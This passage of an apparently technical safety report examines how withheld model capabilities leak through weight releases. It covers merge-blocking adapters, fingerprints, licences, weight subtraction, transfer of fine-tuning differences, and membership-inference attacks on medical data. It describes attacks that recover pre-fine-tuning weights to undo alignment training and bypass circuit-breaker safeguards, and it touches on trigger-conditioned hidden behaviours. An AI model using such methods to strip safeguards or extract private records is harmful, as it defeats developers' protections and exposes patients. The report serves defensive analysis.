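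Jang and colleagues' defence, TRAP², protects adapters as well as whole models. Averaging eight adapters applies each at an eighth of its strength, so TRAP² trains an adapter to work at full strength and fail at other strengths. On eight image tasks, protected adapters averaged 88.13% when used alone, the same as ordinary ones. When one protected adapter was merged with seven unprotected ones, the result scored 23.12% on the protected adapter's task, compared with 48.27% when all eight were unprotected and 42.48% for the base model alone.

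The merged model scored 41.32%, just below the base model, under the merging method that TRAP² resisted least. An attacker with some data for the task could raise this to 45.50% by fine-tuning the merged model, or to 49.15% with a method that learns from the original models' answers. Without TRAP², the same two methods reached 56.86% and 73.82%, so the protection still removed most of the benefit. Jang and colleagues also report success with two sets of maths problems on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and leave wider tests on language models to future work.

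Someone who holds two adapters can still attach one, use it at full strength, and then swap it for the other. TRAP² does not prevent this and is not meant to. TRAP² would matter for a dangerous capability only if the danger came from one model having both skills at once.

This protection can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In Jang and colleagues' tests with pairs of adapters, merging often damaged performance on the unprotected adapter's task as well. They suggest publishing each protected adapter with a short notice that it may not work after merging.

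### Testing modules one at a time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* that models can each pass safety tests and still be unsafe once merged. A developer who tests and approves each module separately has therefore not shown that any combination is safe.

Testing every combination of modules quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. Ten modules allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, even before anyone varies the strength of each. A developer who runs the modules on a server can limit users to the combinations it has tested. Once the modules are published, users choose the combinations and can add models the developer has never seen. Tests of a published module therefore need to include at least some merges with popular models built on the same base. Anyone who merges models also has to test the result, regardless of its parts' safety records.

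### Fingerprints that survive merging

A developer who cannot prevent merging may still be able to prove that it happened by planting a *fingerprint* in the model. This is a distinctive behaviour, such as an odd answer to a secret question. If someone else's product behaves the same way, it probably contains the developer's model. Merging dilutes the fingerprint, though, and early methods worked poorly on merged models. *CTCC* (2025) found that fingerprints faded as the fingerprinted model's share of the merge fell. One older method, HashChain, failed even when that model made up 80% of the merge.

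Several designs from 2026 do much better. *ForgetMark* (2026) makes a model forget chosen facts and uses the gaps as the mark. The gaps stayed detectable over a broad range of mixtures, but further fine-tuning gradually filled them in. *DNF* (2026) found that marks tied to rare words or an unusual style, such as Shakespearean English, survive merging better than marks tied to programming code. Ordinary training probably disturbs such marks less because the model seldom uses those words for anything else.

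*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports perfect detection at every mixture tested, while a rival method did no better than chance. The test used only one pair of closely related 1.7-billion-parameter models. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) hides a string of bits in a model's answers. When the marked model made up 10% of the mixture, 69% of the bits could be read correctly after one merging method and 98.95% after another. Guessing random bits would get about half right, so 69% is a weak signal. When the marked model made up 80%, every bit could be read correctly with both methods.

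So a developer can now expect a good fingerprint to survive a simple merge in which the developer's model has a substantial share. These results don't show whether the fingerprint would also survive if a free-rider merged the model, fine-tuned the result and then filtered its answers.

The developer must also be able to query the suspect model, which is easy if a competitor sells access to it but impossible if someone runs it privately. Fingerprints are therefore much more useful for protecting a business than for containing a virology module. A detected fingerprint also identifies only the model, not the person who leaked it, unless the developer gave each recipient a differently marked copy.

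### What licences can add

A fingerprint is more useful if the developer can act on it. Li and colleagues, who designed MergeBarrier, point out that many models on Hugging Face carry the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-ND 4.0. It forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions, which would include merged models. People ignore such terms, as they did with software before. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a dispute over model railway software, a US appeals court held in 2008 that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. A copyright claim gives developers stronger remedies than a claim for breach of contract, including court orders to stop the infringement. But the case concerned code written by a person, and it is less clear that copyright protects weights produced by training.

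A developer that releases modules only to vetted organisations can rely on a contract instead. The contract could forbid merging and sharing, require the recipient to store the file securely, and give the developer a right to inspect. A hospital or security firm has some reason to comply, because it can be identified and has money and a reputation to lose. The contract does very little to deter someone who obtains a leaked copy, since that person did not sign it.

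## Comparing several released versions of one model

Anyone who has two versions of the same model can subtract the weights of one from those of the other. If only one version includes a withheld module, the difference may be the module itself.

### What subtraction can recover

Suppose a developer publishes weights for two tiers. Let B stand for the base, C for the changes that add cybersecurity and V for the changes that add virology. The lower tier gets B + C and the higher tier gets B + C + V. Someone with both files can calculate

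(B + C + V) − (B + C) = V

This takes no training and no queries. The person could already ask the higher-tier model about virology, so they have not gained a new capability. But they now have the module as a separate file, which they can pass to people who have only the lower tier.

Someone who has only lower tiers can't get virology (V) by adding and subtracting the files, however many they collect, because none of the files contains it. From B, B + C and B + N, where N adds nuclear physics, they can work out only C and N, which lets them build B + C + N.

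This reasoning assumes that the lower tiers learned nothing from virology texts. A GRAM base does learn from some of them, so it may contain traces of virology that subtraction can't isolate but that could speed up relearning.

The versions may also be successive releases. If a developer discovers that a published model contains too much virology knowledge and replaces it with a corrected version, anyone who kept the old file still has the capability.

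### When the releases share a secret original

The arithmetic is less kind to the developer when the thing to be withheld is the original behind all the releases. Let F be a full model, with every capability, that the developer keeps private. The developer fine-tunes F several times, perhaps for different customers, and each time also trains it to refuse dangerous requests. It then publishes the results:

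R₁ = F + D₁, R₂ = F + D₂, R₃ = F + D₃

Nobody outside the company has F or any of the changes D. Subtracting one release from another cancels F and leaves only D₁ − D₂. Each additional release also adds another unknown change, so the original seems safe from reconstruction.

F isn't safe if the developer used LoRA. A LoRA change is the product of two thin matrices, which gives it a simple structure. Subtracting a wrong guess at F from the releases generally leaves differences that lack this structure. With enough releases, F is in practice the only set of weights that fits them all.

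Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) turned this weakness into an attack in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. Their attacker sees only finished models, in which the developer has already added the adapter to the weights. The attacker has no training data and doesn't need to run the models. The team tested the attack on three original models that were already public, so that they could compare the recovered weights with the real ones.

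The table shows how far the weights were from the original's. The errors are exponents of ten, so −4.6 means a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴·⁶, and lower is better.

| Original | Releases compared | Error of a single release | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, from versions tuned on conversations | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
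| Mistral-7B, from versions with further alignment training | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

For the image classifier, this means a typical weight was off by about 0.00000001 after recovery, compared with about 0.005 in a single release. The team averaged the errors on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few badly recovered layers from dominating the result but could also hide them, so it is useful to check the models' behaviour too. On a standard measure of how different two images look, pictures from the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009 against the original's, while pictures from the fine-tuned versions scored 0.514. Averaging the five releases barely helped (0.482). The recovered Mistral models also gave answers very similar to the original's, which means the attack had undone the alignment training.

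The Stable Diffusion releases are the most realistic part of the experiment, because other people made them and posted them on a public marketplace. The team made the Mistral releases by training on different random samples of the same data, and a real developer's versions would probably vary more. Varying the size of the changes offers little protection, though. The attack still worked on six Stable Diffusion releases whose adapters ranged from rank 8 to rank 100, with an image difference of 0.073.

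Larger changes made recovery harder when the number of releases stayed the same. In tests on the image classifier, the error rose sharply when the adapters' rank increased from 16 to 32. In one set of these tests it reached −4.8, hardly better than with a single release. This may be of limited comfort to a developer, because an attacker may only have to wait for more releases, and Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer of them.

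They wrote that they knew of no defence but hoped someone would find a training method that makes the attack require an impractical number of releases. There is still no known tested defence against this attack.

No one has published an extension of the attack to fully fine-tuned models, which Horwitz and colleagues call probably the hardest case. Full fine-tuning doesn't force the changes into the simple structure that makes it possible to recover the original of a LoRA-tuned model. This is a reason to expect the attack to be harder, but not evidence that the original is safe. ArrowCloak also had no published attack for its first year.

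*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to prevent someone from piecing together a model that a group trains and runs jointly, with different participants holding different parts. The system keeps transforming the weights so that parts copied at different times don't fit together. In tests on a Llama model with one billion parameters, making such parts work together took at least 60% of the computation needed to train the model to the same level from scratch. This method can't protect a published release, because the parts of a release have to fit together for anyone to use it.

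When Horwitz and colleagues warned of this risk, they knew of no developer that had used LoRA to align several published versions of a large model. A developer could create the risk by accident, for example by fine-tuning a private model with LoRA for paying customers and letting each customer download their own version.

### Adding a capability or taking it away

The same attack can be harmless or very damaging, depending on how the developer made the releases. If the developer trains a base model without virology and publishes several versions of it, each with a different harmless module, someone who compares them can at best recover the base model, which contains no virology.

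Suppose the developer trains one model on everything and publishes several versions, each with a small update that suppresses virology. The original model still has the full capability, so an attacker who recovers it regains virology and everything else the updates suppressed, without needing any virology texts.

Even a single release of this second design offers weak protection, because a little fine-tuning can restore a suppressed capability, as it did in the password-locked models. An attacker with several releases can also recover the original weights without retraining the altered ones.

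Publishing the original model alongside the restricted version makes the restriction pointless and reveals how it works. *Watch the Weights* (2025) presents a way for developers to monitor fine-tuned models by comparing their weights with those of the base model. An experiment on a model protected by circuit breaking showed that the same comparison could also help someone bypass the safeguard. The paper acknowledges that the technique is dual-use.

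Someone with both versions may not have to give up the newer one's improvements. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, try to repair abilities that fine-tuning accidentally damaged while keeping what it added. They use only a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, without any retraining.

Adding a capability to a clean base is therefore the safer design for published weights, but it takes more work because the developer has to keep the subject out of the base's training data, which is difficult when labels are missing. The design also stops protecting V if someone leaks the higher tier.

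### Moving a weight difference to a newer model

An extracted module would be less of a problem if it stopped working when the developer released the next model. But developers have good reason to want modules that keep working, because repeating all their fine-tuning for every new base is expensive. Chat Vector (2023) took the difference between a chat model and its base and added it to models that had been trained further in other languages.

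Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tested this kind of transfer on whole programmes of fine-tuning at Meta. They took the difference between Llama 3 Instruct, which follows instructions and holds conversations, and the Llama 3 base. They then added it to the newer Llama 3.1 base:

W(new, tuned) = W(new base) + [W(old, tuned) − W(old base)]

At 70 billion parameters, the new base with the old difference added reached about 95% of the average performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned in the usual way. On a set of programming problems, the new base alone solved 39.0%, the base with the old difference solved 78.7%, and Llama 3.1 Instruct solved 80.5%.

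The old Llama 3 Instruct does about as well as the transferred version, which reached 95%, when both are scored against the same model. On competition maths, for example, the old model scored 50.0%, the transferred version 49.8% and Llama 3.1 Instruct 66.2%. So the experiment shows that the old fine-tuning kept almost all of its effect on the newer base, but not that the newer base made it much better. Where Meta had improved its fine-tuning between versions, the transferred model mostly lacked the improvement.

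For a withheld module, the more relevant test used a specialised model. Someone outside Meta had fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 base on medicine, and Cao and colleagues moved that difference to Llama 3.1. These are the scores on medical exam questions, in per cent:

| Subject | Llama 3 Instruct | Medical model on Llama 3 | Medical difference moved to Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 74.8 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
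| Clinical knowledge | 75.1 | 94.3 | 89.4 |
| College biology | 81.9 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| College medicine | 71.7 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| Medical genetics | 84.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Professional medicine | 77.2 | 93.0 | 90.1 |

The transferred model kept about four fifths of the medical model's average lead over Llama 3 Instruct across the six subjects. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary Llama 3.1 model, so some of that lead may come from the newer base. Adding half of the medical difference and half of Llama 3.1's instruction tuning raised general scores but lowered the medical average from about 90% to 84%.

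Transfers were also predictable. Cao and colleagues estimated each score as the new base's score plus the improvement that fine-tuning had given the old base. These estimates explained more than 99% of the variation in the actual scores, which were about 98% as high as predicted. Someone with a difference could therefore predict fairly well how it would work on a new base before trying it.

The method requires both bases to have the same architecture and vocabulary. A leaked module would probably fail on a new base trained from scratch, for the same reason that separately trained models don't merge well. But developers often update a model without retraining it from scratch, so a module leaked from one version may work on the next. To make the leaked module useless, a developer would have to change the weights much more than a normal update does.

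A module might also work on older models. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) studies transfer between versions of Llama, OLMo and Tülu, both from older to newer and from newer to older. A developer that stops publishing its models therefore can't rule out that a module leaked from a later, private version would work on older published versions of the same family, which are still available.

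### What a difference reveals about its training

When a developer releases a fine-tuned model but keeps its training data secret, comparing the model with its base can still reveal something about the data. Cao and colleagues found that the weight differences between fine-tuned models and their bases were close to perpendicular when the models were trained on unrelated data, but noticeably similar for Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose training data overlapped. Similar weight differences can therefore suggest that two models share training data.

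Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning. They compared *activations*, the numbers a model calculates while it reads, rather than weights, though the method requires both models' weights. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same ordinary web text, which was unrelated to the fine-tuning. The differences between the two models' activations on the first few tokens still pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning.

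Exaggerating this difference made the fine-tuned model write text like its training data. One model had learned a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

The team tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that was given the results of the comparison and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the comparison identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse at describing the training in detail. The first scored at least four points out of five for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

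These models make the task easy because each was trained on thousands of texts about one subject. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad training, such as teaching a model to hold conversations, left little or no trace. A developer can therefore hide a module's subject fairly easily, although mixing in unrelated text made some models learn the intended facts less well.

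In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own fine-tuning. They made 4,760 small weight differences, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. For example, one model compared language models to basketball stars when a message began with its code, and otherwise answered normally. The team used all but 100 of the differences to train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model name its hidden topic.

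On the remaining 100, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. The fine-tuned models' own answers scored 1.21 when they were asked directly, and guesses at the topic based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well (4.66) when an invisible character replaced the code, although its training had included no triggers of that kind.

In a second experiment, models each learned about news events from 100 invented stories, and a new adapter summarised those events. But an adapter trained for either experiment was essentially useless in the other. Interpreting an unfamiliar module this way would require thousands of similar examples with known answers, so the method is still far from interpreting any weight difference on demand.

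Even the number of training examples can sometimes be estimated from a model's weights. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures were used to train adapters for Stable Diffusion. Small sets tend to produce larger weight changes, probably because the model overfits them sooner. For sets of one to six pictures, the estimates were off by 0.36 pictures on average. When the possible sizes were 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, the method chose the correct one about 92% of the time.

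Salama and colleagues suggest that such estimates could help researchers understand what it would cost to reproduce a model. That would also interest someone deciding whether to relearn a withheld capability, but the evidence covers only image adapters made with a known training procedure. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) presents a more ambitious method, which uses a language model's weights before and after fine-tuning to search for other texts that would train the model as effectively as the originals. If such a method worked well for a specialised module, keeping the training texts secret would do less to prevent others from building a similar one.

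For a hospital, the worst leak might be a single patient's record. A *membership test* checks only whether a given record was in the training data, so it requires less than the extraction test on FlexOlmo did. Fine-tuned models usually predict their training texts especially well, but some texts are easy for any model to predict. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base helps to show whether a text was in the fine-tuning data or is just easy to predict.

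Ran, He and colleagues (2025, *LoRA-Leak*) measured how much comparing a fine-tuned model with its base helps an attacker identify training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA on 8,000 medical exam questions and tested whether an attacker could tell 512 of those questions from 512 new ones. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random training question above a random new one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best test without the base scored 0.689, and the same test with the base as a reference scored 0.775. The comparison also raised the score from 0.735 to 0.765 on news articles and from 0.687 to 0.721 on conversations.

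These scores are too low to prove that any particular record was in the training data, but they could still mean a serious leak if someone tested thousands of patients. The models had made only three passes through their training data. After ten passes, some tests were almost perfect.

Ran and colleagues tried four defences, and two of them reduced the risk without making the model much less useful: leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training. Dropout lowered the best score by up to 0.154, but using the base as a reference still helped the attacker. Differential privacy, which FlexOlmo's designers recommend for sensitive records, did not give useful protection in these experiments without making the model worse at its task.
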